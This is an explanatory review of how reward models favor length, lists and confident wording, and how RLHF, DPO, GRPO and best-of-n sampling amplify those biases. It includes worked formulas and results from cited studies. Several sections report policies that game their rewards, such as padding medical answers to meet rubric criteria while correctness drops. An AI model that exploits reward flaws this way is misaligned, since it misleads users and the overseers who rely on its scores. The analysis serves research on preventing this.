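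The reward models' strong preference for structured answers, such as lists, closely matched people's preference. In the training data, the structured answer had won 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had structure. The answer with jargon had won only 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had jargon, but the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the rewritten pairs that tested jargon. They also differed on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness.

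Across five traits, the average correlation between the trait and the preferred answer was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Counting winners can exaggerate a preference but cannot reverse it, so the opposite signs suggest that the model had learned something these people did not want. However, these people had not labelled the training data, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a trait more easily when it is the main difference between two answers.

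Reward correlates much less with length in the newest results than in those of 2023. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public leaderboard. They sampled 64 answers to each of 512 prompts and found an average correlation between length and reward of 0.10 in absolute value, compared with the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the prompts and the models that wrote the answers differed.

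Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. For school mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, a concise one averaging 171 words and a verbose one averaging 477. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer equally often in either form. The oldest model tested did better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer ones did worse when it was verbose, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

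Fein and colleagues also found a subtler stylistic preference. For each of ten language models, they measured how typical an answer was of that model's writing compared with the others'. All five reward models scored answers partly according to this resemblance. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. A likely source is preference data that contains many answers from a few families of models.

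Confidence remains a clearer problem than length. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers without otherwise changing them. Every reward model scored the same wrong answer higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The hedge often outweighed correctness, though a mild preference for directness would be reasonable between two correct answers. In another test, the researchers recorded whether each reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to that answer and checked which level the model preferred. The correlation between the preferred level and whether the model had picked the correct answer was 0.35 for the best model and close to zero for the oldest.

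## Why optimizing against the reward enlarges the preference

A reward gap of 0.20 in favor of lists over plain sentences corresponds to a 55% preference for the list when two answers are equally good. After policy optimization, the share of answers that use lists also depends on the base policy and on β, the weight on the KL penalty, and can be far above 55%.

### The best policy for a given reward

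For a single prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sums run over all possible answers y, and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. The standard way to find a maximum under such a constraint is to introduce a multiplier λ and set the derivative for each π(y) to zero. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the steps in an appendix. The condition is

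r(y) − β [ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0

and solving it for π(y) gives the optimal policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Each answer's base probability is multiplied by a weight, exp(r(y)/β). Dividing by Z, the sum of these products, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived it for problems with a KL penalty by 2007, and researchers fine-tuning language models later rediscovered it largely independently. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the base policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so the optimal policy is the updated belief. Without the penalty there is no prior, and the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring answers.

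### From a 55% preference to 97% of answers

Suppose the base policy writes 20% of its answers to the sleep question as lists. Suppose also that everything else that affects the reward varies in the same way among lists and plain answers. Those other differences then multiply the total weight of both groups by the same factor and cancel out. Only the gap remains:

odds of a list under π* = odds of a list under π₀ × exp(gap / β)

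A 20% share means odds of 0.25. At β = 1 the factor is 1.22, which raises the odds to 0.31 and the share to 23%. At β = 0.1 the factor is 7.4, and lists become the majority. The table applies the same calculation to two other starting points.

| β | Odds of a list multiplied by | Share from a base of 1% | Share from a base of 20% | Share from a base of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.2% | 23% | 55% |
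| 0.1 | 7.4 | 7% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 36% | 93% | 98% |
| 0.04 | 151 | 60% | 97% | 99% |

The raters prefer lists 55% of the time, whatever the value of β. The optimal policy writes lists at that rate only when β = 1 and the base policy writes them half the time. The factor 1.22 is the raters' odds, 55/45, and a smaller β raises these odds to a higher power, 1/β. In Bayesian terms, setting β to 0.1 has the same effect as counting the evidence from a 55–45 split ten times.

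The KL penalty does not prevent this because it is almost zero for small changes to the policy. Raising the share of lists from 20% to 21% adds 0.002 to the expected reward and moves the policy by only 0.0003 nats. Any positive gap, however small, therefore shifts the optimum. Each further point adds more to the penalty than the last, and the share settles where the added penalty equals the added reward. But the divergence reaches at most ln(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats, when every answer is a list. That policy adds 0.16 to the expected reward, so even it beats the base policy once β falls below about 0.1.

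DPO has the same target. At β = 0.1, fitting a 55% preference requires a difference of 2.0 between the two responses' log probability ratios, which again multiplies the odds by 7.4.

### Length has no natural ceiling

A policy cannot write more than 100% of its answers as lists, but it can keep making them longer. Suppose the lengths of the base policy's answers follow a bell curve and the reward rises steadily with length, by w for each standard deviation. Let z be an answer's length in standard deviations from the mean. The bell curve is proportional to exp(−z²/2), and multiplying it by the weight gives

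exp(−z²/2) · exp(wz/β) ∝ exp(−(z − w/β)²/2)

The optimal policy's lengths follow the same bell curve as the base policy's, with the centre moved by w/β standard deviations. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time when the lengths differ by one standard deviation, w is 0.20. For a base policy that averages 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the optimal policy averages 210 words at β = 1, 300 at β = 0.1 and 400 at β = 0.05.

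The base policy writes more than 300 words in about one answer in 44, and more than 400 in about one in 32,000. At β = 0.05, the typical answer is longer than almost anything the base policy writes. If the raters compared answers from that policy, they saw hardly any this long, so the reward model is extrapolating when it scores one.

The formula also needs the average weight under the base policy to be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* notes that this always holds when the number of possible answers is finite or the reward has an upper limit, but can fail otherwise. If very long answers were more common than a bell curve allows and the reward kept rising with length, there might be no optimum, because the policy could always do better by giving even longer answers. Developers normally cap answer length, which makes the set of answers finite, but the cap may then be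 the only thing that stops answers from getting longer.

### The covariance identity

Shapira and colleagues derive the change for any trait that has a numerical measure, without assuming a bell curve or equal quality. Their β is the inverse of the one in the formulas above. With β kept as the weight on the penalty, their identity is

E\*[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

Here g measures the trait. It could be 1 for a list and 0 for anything else, or it could be a word count. E\* is the average under the optimal policy, and E₀ and Cov₀ are the average and covariance under the base policy. Optimization increases the trait exactly when the base policy's answers with more of it tend to have larger weights. A developer could estimate the right-hand side from samples of the base policy before any training. A similar identity holds for best-of-n sampling, with a power of the answer's reward rank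 in place of the exponential weight.

When optimization is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately Cov₀(g, r)/β. For a yes/no trait with base share p, this becomes

change in share ≈ p(1 − p) · gap / β

In the running example, p(1 − p) is 0.16. At β = 1, the approximation gives 23.2%, close to the exact value of 23.4%. At β = 0.1, it gives 52%, while the exact value is 65%, so the approximation is useful only when the reward has a mild effect.

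The identity also applies to traits that raters do not care about. Suppose that length and confidence correlate at 0.3 in the base policy's answers, both are normally distributed, and the reward depends only on length. At β = 0.1 and w = 0.20, length rises by two standard deviations and confidence by 0.6. Lamparth and colleagues argue that spurious traits correlate with one another, so a trait can become more common without any label tilt of its own.

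### Traits that hardly move, and traits that reverse

The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the base policy always shows a trait or never does. Shapira and colleagues apply this to factual questions. If the base policy almost never agrees with a user's mistake on a question, optimization has almost no agreement to amplify.

The factor applies separately to each prompt, so the average share of lists under the base policy doesn't determine how much optimization raises it. A base policy that writes lists 20% of the time overall might do so at that rate on every prompt, or it might always write lists on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest. With the same reward gap on every prompt, β = 0.1 raises the share to 65% in the first case and leaves it at 20% in the second.

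Strong optimization can make a trait common even if it is rare in the base model. In the table, a trait that starts at 1% reaches only 7% at β = 0.1 but 60% at β = 0.04, because at a given β the odds grow by the same factor wherever they start. A trait stays at zero only if its base probability is exactly zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that every answer with a positive base probability keeps some probability at the optimum, so answers without the trait never disappear entirely if the base model can produce them.

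In practice, sampling gives some protection against this amplification, because PPO and GRPO learn only from answers the policy writes. If 1% of answers contained lists, about half of all groups of 64 answers would have none, so GRPO could not reinforce lists in those groups.

Strong optimization can even reverse the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case where every answer with the trait gets the same moderate reward, but a few answers without it score far higher. For example, suppose every list scores 0.20, while 99% of plain answers score 0 and 1% score 1. Lists still score 0.19 higher on average. From a base of 20%, their share rises to about 28% at β = 0.3. At β = 0.1 it falls below 1%, because the rare high-scoring plain answers each have a weight of about 22,000, compared with 7.4 for a list. Those few answers might be excellent, or they might contain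 flaws that the reward model misses.

Differences in spread can have the same effect as a few exceptional answers. If rewards follow a bell curve within each group, with standard deviation s₁ for lists and s₀ for plain answers, the odds of a list change by a factor of

exp(gap/β + (s₁² − s₀²) / (2β²))

The second term grows faster than the first as β shrinks. With s₀ = 1, s₁ = 0.95 and a gap of 0.20, the direction reverses when β falls below about 0.24. That exact figure is unreliable because it assumes the bell curve holds far beyond the best answers a real policy writes, but the average gap reliably predicts the direction only under weak optimization. Shapira and colleagues plotted rewards for three prompts and found distributions with different amounts of skew, so real reward models do not necessarily produce equal spreads.

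### When a slim majority takes over

Optimization can enlarge a preference even when the labels contain no mistakes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a question for which 51% of labellers prefer one answer and 49% the other. Even if the reward model represents this split accurately, without a penalty the policy with the highest expected reward gives the majority's answer every time.

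The penalty weakens this effect without changing its direction. If the base policy gives the two answers equally often, a 51% majority becomes 60% of the output at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. Xiao and colleagues report that a majority of more than 70% becomes more than 99% of the output at β = 0.1. They call this near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse."

They also use the term for a different problem, which comes from the base policy. Suppose the base policy gives one answer 99% of the time and the other 1%, while people prefer the rarer answer by 70 to 30. At β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the preferred answer only 2.3% of the time. The reward is accurate here too, but the penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy's 99-to-1 split. Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of sampled answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the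 base policy often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, since each additional token lowers an answer's probability.

That second problem matters less for stylistic traits, because amplification depends on the combined probability of all the responses that share the trait. Any particular 300-word list is extremely improbable, but a policy can still write half of its answers as lists because there are so many possible lists.

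Other researchers also attribute collapse to the objective. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the standard objective can reduce diversity whichever algorithm is used, for example when the penalty is weak. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the same exponential effect in image generators, where lowering β turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability.

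Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why 51% of the labels favor one answer. If every user would find that answer slightly better, always giving it is correct. If 51% of users want one thing and 49% want another, always giving the majority's choice fails almost half of them. The pooled labels look the same in both cases, so the reward model cannot distinguish them. If the tilt exists only in the labels, the answers are equally good by definition, and moving to 97% lists does not improve them.

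Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. With the right weight on the bonus, the optimal policy reproduces the split in the reward model's preferences, 51 to 49 in their example. Training with the bonus alone sometimes produced broken text, including one sample that repeated a single word, so they restricted the bonus to answers that the base policy is reasonably likely to write. Compared with the standard KL penalty, the restricted bonus reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model by 29% on Llama-2-7B at β = 1 and by 41% on OPT-1.3B at β = 0.1. It cannot remove a bias that comes from the labels, because a policy that matches the reward model's preferences also matches its 55% preference for lists.

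### Limits of the model

PPO does not reach the optimal policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula for how much a policy loses by falling short:

best possible objective − objective of π = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

A small β therefore makes the target more extreme but also reduces how much the objective drops when the policy misses it. At β = 0.05, the optimal share of lists is 93%, yet a policy still at 20% has an objective only 0.08 lower, which is small compared with the reward differences between good and bad answers. Training that stops early could therefore leave the share well below 93%. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that early stopping reduces the bias in the trained policy but not in the target.

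Their training runs suggest that length growth under PPO levels off sooner than the formula predicts, though three settings per model is weak evidence. With standard KL-penalized PPO on Llama-2-7B, average answer length was 108 tokens at β = 1, 115 at β = 0.5 and 131 at β = 0.1. In the bell-curve model, length rises in proportion to 1/β, so only a ninth of the total increase should come between β = 1 and β = 0.5, but almost a third did. On OPT-1.3B, length rose from 89 to 111 over that first step and then stayed at 110.

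The error can also be in the opposite direction. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses tasks where an answer is either valid or invalid. It makes a qualitative prediction that if the model cannot represent the optimal policy exactly, a small β can drive it toward fewer and fewer valid answers, leaving it with less variety than the optimum has.

The simple odds formula also assumes that a trait is unrelated to quality, which is rarely true. Lamparth and colleagues describe spurious traits as partly informative about quality. If lists also tend to contain better advice, worth another 0.30 in reward, the total gap is 0.50. At β = 0.1, the share of lists then rises from 20% to 97%. The tilt alone would raise it to 65%, and the better advice alone would raise it to 83%. A large increase in lists after training therefore does not show how much of it came from the raters' bias.

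The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Doubling all rewards leaves every ranking unchanged, but at β = 0.1 it raises the share of lists from 65% to 93%. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way can therefore produce very different policies.

Several ordinary choices change this scale. A reward model that overfits its labels can exaggerate differences, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that β may then partly correct for this. Random label errors shrink the differences. An error rate of 10% lowers the gap for lists to 0.16 and reduces their share at β = 0.1 from 65% to 55%. But the errors also shrink quality differences, and a developer who lowers β to 0.08 to compensate brings lists back to 65%. GRPO changes the scale separately for each prompt by dividing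 by the spread of rewards in the group.

The same β can have very different effects on different tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes training a small model with penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on tasks with checkable answers, and compares the results with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. At β = 0.3 on the PantryPlan task, the penalized model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, slightly more than the 79.7% for rehearsal. With the same penalty on another task, MathIR, it solved 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for rehearsal.

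## Longer answers under PPO

In theory, even a small reward for length can make a policy's answers much longer, although PPO may stop well short of the optimum. Singhal and colleagues measured how much PPO lengthens answers in practice. They used it to train instruction-tuned versions of Llama-7B, a small open model from Meta, against reward models built from the WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD preferences.

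Other researchers had already seen answers get longer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and Singhal and colleagues trace the observation back to that paper. They say most later work dismissed the added length as a side effect of PPO, and they wanted to know how much of the gain in reward came from length.

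They used a KL weight of β = 0.04 and trained for 150 to 200 steps, sampling each model's answers to 500 held-out prompts before and after training.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after | Gain in reward | Gain at equal length | Share of gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

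Answers more than doubled in length on WebGPT and grew by 59% on RLCD. The 27% growth on Stack Exchange is probably an underestimate, because test answers could run to only about 256 tokens and nearly all must have reached that limit. On WebGPT, training answers were cut off at 156 tokens, yet test answers averaged 230. The policy had apparently become so unlikely to stop within 156 tokens that it kept going once the limit was higher.

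One WebGPT prompt was about why adults don't roll out of bed. Before PPO, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote seven sentences, added discomfort, safety concerns and medical conditions, and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort.

### Comparing answers of the same length

To separate the effect of length from other effects, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin, they subtracted the average reward before training from the average after it. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers. The result is the gain at equal length in the table.

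For example, suppose that answers of about 100 tokens get a reward of 0 and answers of about 200 tokens get a reward of 1, before and after training. If training raises the share of longer answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The reward within each length bin hasn't changed, so the method attributes the whole gain of 0.6 to length.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is based on little data, because answer lengths before and after training hardly overlapped and few length bins held answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the KL weight tripled to 0.12, which kept WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. Length still explained most of the gain on two of the three datasets. The share not due to length was 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack Exchange.

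The method also counts some real improvements as effects of length, since an answer that gains a useful fourth tip moves into a longer bin. The 2% means that the reward model scored the new answers hardly any higher than old answers of the same length, not that 98% of the gain was padding.

### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues then removed the learned reward altogether and trained with

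r(y) = 1 − |length of y / L − 1|

where L is a target of 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack Exchange and 120 on RLCD. An answer of half the target length scores 0.5, one that hits the target scores 1, and one that exceeds it by 10% scores 0.9. The content has no effect on the score.

A simpler baseline drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate against the starting model, with average length in tokens in brackets.

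| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, chance moves a win rate by about two points either way, so the first two rows are too close to tell apart. By this measure, a reward model trained on thousands of human comparisons did no better than a formula that counts tokens.

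Longest-of-eight did worse than length-only PPO on WebGPT and RLCD, although its answers were longer. It only selected among the starting model's answers and did not change the model. PPO must therefore have changed something besides length, even when length was the only thing rewarded. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetitive padding is improbable under the base policy and so incurs a large penalty, while more descriptive writing adds tokens with a smaller one. The runs without the penalty fit this account, since their answers were even longer on both datasets and won less often.

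The baseline may also be weak because the longest of eight samples is by definition unusual, and some of these answers may be long because the model drifted off topic. The Stack Exchange results do not help in choosing between the explanations, because all four methods produced answers close to the length cap there.

Singhal and colleagues judged these comparisons with AlpacaFarm, which prompts several OpenAI models to imitate a panel of human annotators, and they warn that it may favour long answers. That bias cannot explain why longest-of-eight lost to shorter answers, but it could have raised the win rates of both kinds of PPO over the starting model. A 58% win rate is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer the trained model.

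The longest-of-eight baseline also gives a rough estimate of how strong a length preference the WebGPT policy was responding to. If lengths follow a bell curve, the longest of eight answers is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. That gap is 41 tokens on WebGPT, which implies a standard deviation of about 29 tokens, so PPO lengthened answers by about 4.5 standard deviations. The reward rose by 0.82 in total, or 0.18 per standard deviation. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a preference of about 54.5% for an answer one standard deviation longer, almost the same as the 55% in the running example.

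Dividing 0.18 by β = 0.04 predicts an increase of 4.5 standard deviations, which matches the measured increase. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the same calculation for RLCD predicts about 1,100 extra tokens and the answers actually grew by 35. But the WebGPT result is at least consistent with a very slight preference more than doubling answer length.

### Length growth under DPO

DPO lengthens answers too. When Singhal and colleagues ran it on their three datasets, the average answer length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The increase was smaller than under PPO on all three datasets.

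Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, on two sets of human preferences and compared the length of its answers with the lengths in the data. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. The answers got longer as β was lowered from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.05.

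The bell-curve model shows how a difference of three or four tokens can have such an effect. Suppose the reward rises by k per token and the lengths of answers to the same prompt have variance s². When k is small, preferred answers are longer than rejected ones by about k·s² tokens on average. The optimal policy lengthens its answers by k·s²/β. So if the base policy's lengths vary as much as those in the labelled pairs,

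increase in average length ≈ (preferred length − rejected length) / β

For the dialogue data, the difference is 3.9 tokens. The predicted increase is 39 tokens at β = 0.1 and 78 tokens at β = 0.05, which would double the length of a typical answer. For the summaries, the predicted increases are 27 and 54 tokens respectively, from a starting length of about 36. These predictions are rough because real lengths are more skewed than a bell curve, particularly in the dialogues, but they are in the range of the doubling that Park and colleagues observed.

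A larger β limits the total growth, but it can increase the share of the change that goes to length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, at seven values of β. For each model, they calculated how much of the variation in ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), the log ratio that DPO uses as its reward, length alone could predict on new answers. Length predicted more of it in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more when training kept the policy closer to its starting point.

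Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a model relies on the simplest features first when its capacity, or how far it can change, is limited. This is compatible with the results from Park and colleagues. A tightly constrained policy changes little, but much of that change is in length.

### Newer models and rubric rewards

If weaker models depend more on length, the problem might fade as models improve. Recent reward models' scores also correlate much less with length than those of the 2023 models did. But newer training methods sometimes replace the learned reward with one that favours length in a different way, so answers can still grow longer.

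One such method scores answers with a rubric, a prompt-specific list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". A language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO and rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical prompts. The model's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, they grew from 2,067 to 3,444.

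The rubrics favored longer answers even though no rater had chosen one here. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% to criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content. An answer with more material has more chances to meet the first kind of criterion and loses little under the second.

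The training results fit this explanation. The share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among answers to the same prompt at different points in training, longer ones met more of the presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to how many of the other criteria they met. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. They did not retrain the model with different rubric weights, which would have tested the cause directly.

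The longer answers were probably worse overall. For a run with an accurate verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues used three leading language models to compare answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The instruction to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one may have shifted the results somewhat toward the original model, but it seems a reasonable standard for medical advice.

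Some developers now guard against growth in length from the start. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), another study of rubric training, describes runs with no KL penalty in which answers longer than 4,096 tokens lose reward, with the penalty reaching up to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. Answers in such runs may stay at a moderate length even if the rest of the reward favours longer ones.

The effect persists in newer models, but the evidence now comes more from rubrics than from ordinary preference labels. In the 2026 results, answers grew much longer when models were rewarded for including more content. Those models were small, so it is unclear how much the largest chat models lengthen their answers under similar rewards.

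### When the algorithm lengthens answers

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO, which may lengthen answers for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a division in GRPO's loss explains part of the growth in answer length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose answers became steadily longer. Many researchers had taken this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length.

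GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 400, both have an advantage of −1. Each token in the short answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token in the long one gets −0.0025. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also encourages short correct answers more than long ones.

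To test this, Liu and colleagues removed the division by length and the division by the spread of rewards in the group, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers got longer under both versions while the reward was rising, but when it levelled off, only the GRPO answers kept getting longer. Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers on five test sets. The loss therefore caused part of the growth, but not all of it.

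Liu and colleagues found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, even though the PPO formula does not contain it. One of them is TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used. Some of the length growth in Singhal and colleagues' PPO results could therefore come from this division, though they may have run a different version of TRL from the one Liu and colleagues inspected.

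In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) think this explanation is incomplete, because a longer answer also adds more terms to the sum that GRPO divides. They reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. A negative advantage lowers the probability of the tokens in an answer, including the token that ends it, so the policy becomes less likely to stop.

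For PPO, they calculate that the average loss on an answer of T tokens is approximately proportional to

−R / (T(1 − λ))

where R is the final reward minus the value model's prediction just before the end, and λ is a smoothing parameter, usually 0.95. With R = −0.5, this quantity is 0.10 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.05 for one of 200. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the longer answer. If R is positive, it favours the shorter one.

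Fatemi and colleagues tested this on four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently failed to solve. Every answer received a reward of −0.5, regardless of length. The answers still grew longer during training, and the loss fell as they did. This is the clearest evidence that PPO can lengthen answers even when longer answers don't earn more reward.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also compares two simpler training methods. Training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training only on correct ones, which again suggests that the way training handles failures affects length.

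It is less clear how much these effects matter in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the division in GRPO has only a modest effect, because the contributions of good and bad answers in each step roughly balance. A related algorithm, GSPO, discards more of the contribution from bad answers and tends to shorten outputs. In *NGRPO* (2025), test answers became steadily shorter under PPO, GRPO and a GRPO variant called DAPO.

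PPO's KL penalty can also work against length. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) explains that the penalty accumulates over tokens, so a longer answer tends to lose more reward. The paper adds a length bonus to offset this and encourage longer reasoning.

DPO's algorithm may itself affect output length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's training objective is sensitive to length, and reports that a modified version shortens outputs by 10–40%. But the modification is also designed to weaken the preference for verbosity that DPO learns from the labels, so the reduction does not show how much of the original growth came from the objective.

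### Telling the two causes apart

Changing the reward while holding the algorithm fixed can separate these causes. Singhal and colleagues did this with a harmlessness reward model trained on Anthropic's data. The model scored longer answers slightly lower (a correlation of about −0.3), and training against it with PPO did not make answers longer. When they balanced the Stack Exchange labels by length, PPO produced answers shorter than the starting model's. If the division in TRL had been the main cause of the growth, answers should have grown in these runs too.

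The formula from Fatemi and colleagues does not fit the original runs well either. The starting model's average reward was −0.45 on WebGPT but +4.4 on RLCD. If the sign of the reward determined whether answers got longer or shorter, they should have become shorter on RLCD, but they grew by 59%. This comparison is approximate because R also depends on the value model's prediction, which changes during training.

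*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar contrast under GRPO. Answers shrank almost to nothing with a reward based only on the outcome, but with a rubric reward for the reasoning and no length penalty, they grew until training became unstable.

The reverse experiment keeps the reward and changes the loss. Liu and colleagues did this with a reward that checked only whether the final answer was right, so it used no preference labels. Running GRPO and Dr. GRPO against the same preference-trained reward model would show how much of the growth in a chat model's answer length comes from the division by length. Any growth that remained under Dr. GRPO would suggest the reward as a cause.

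Adding the same constant to every reward would be another test and is easy to do. It doesn't change the optimal policy, so if answers became longer or shorter, the algorithm would have to be the cause.

Existing training runs offer some evidence about which cause is at work, because the two would produce different relations between length and reward. When a reward model favours length, the longer answers to a prompt tend to score higher, as they did on WebGPT. In the mathematics experiments, the long answers were mostly wrong. Fatemi and colleagues report that one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used an average of 3,204 tokens in its correct answers on a standard test and 10,436 in its incorrect ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found longer wrong answers when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO. This pattern alone does not prove that the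 algorithm causes the extra length, since harder problems may need longer attempts and also produce more errors.

A preference for length in the reward better explains the 2023 results, though the algorithm may have contributed. For the rubric results, it is less clear how much each contributed, because Mahmoud and colleagues used standard GRPO and did not compare it with a corrected loss. Best-of-n sampling avoids this uncertainty because it involves no training, so if the selected answers are longer on average, the cause must be the reward.

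## What best-of-n sampling selects

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the model unchanged, so its effect follows exactly from how the reward model ranks the base policy's answers.

### How selection reweights answers

An answer's reward quantile, U, is the share of the base policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than it does. The median answer has a quantile of 0.5 and the best possible answer has a quantile of 1. An answer among the n draws wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability U^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the winner, so Shapira and colleagues obtain

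probability after selection = base probability × n · U^(n−1)

Their proof assumes that two draws never tie for the highest reward.

With n = 16, the best possible answer becomes 16 times as likely and an answer at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely, while the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the top 17% of answers gain probability, and with n = 64 this falls to the top 6%.

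The same rule gives the best-of-n version of the covariance identity:

Eₙ[g] − E₀[g] = n · Cov₀(g, U^(n−1))

Here Eₙ is the average over selected answers, and the other symbols are the same as for training. Lists become more common exactly when their average U^(n−1) is higher than that of plain answers. For large n, U^(n−1) is close to zero except near the top of the ranking, so the change depends on how often lists appear among the highest scores.

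Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the rewards rank the samples. Doubling every reward affects training as halving β would, but it doesn't change which sample best-of-n selects.

### How far selection moves the policy

The KL divergence is the average of ln(n · U^(n−1)) over the selected answers. Among those answers ln U averages −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 1.20 nats for n = 8, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Doubling n doubles the number of answers to generate but adds less than 0.7 nats.

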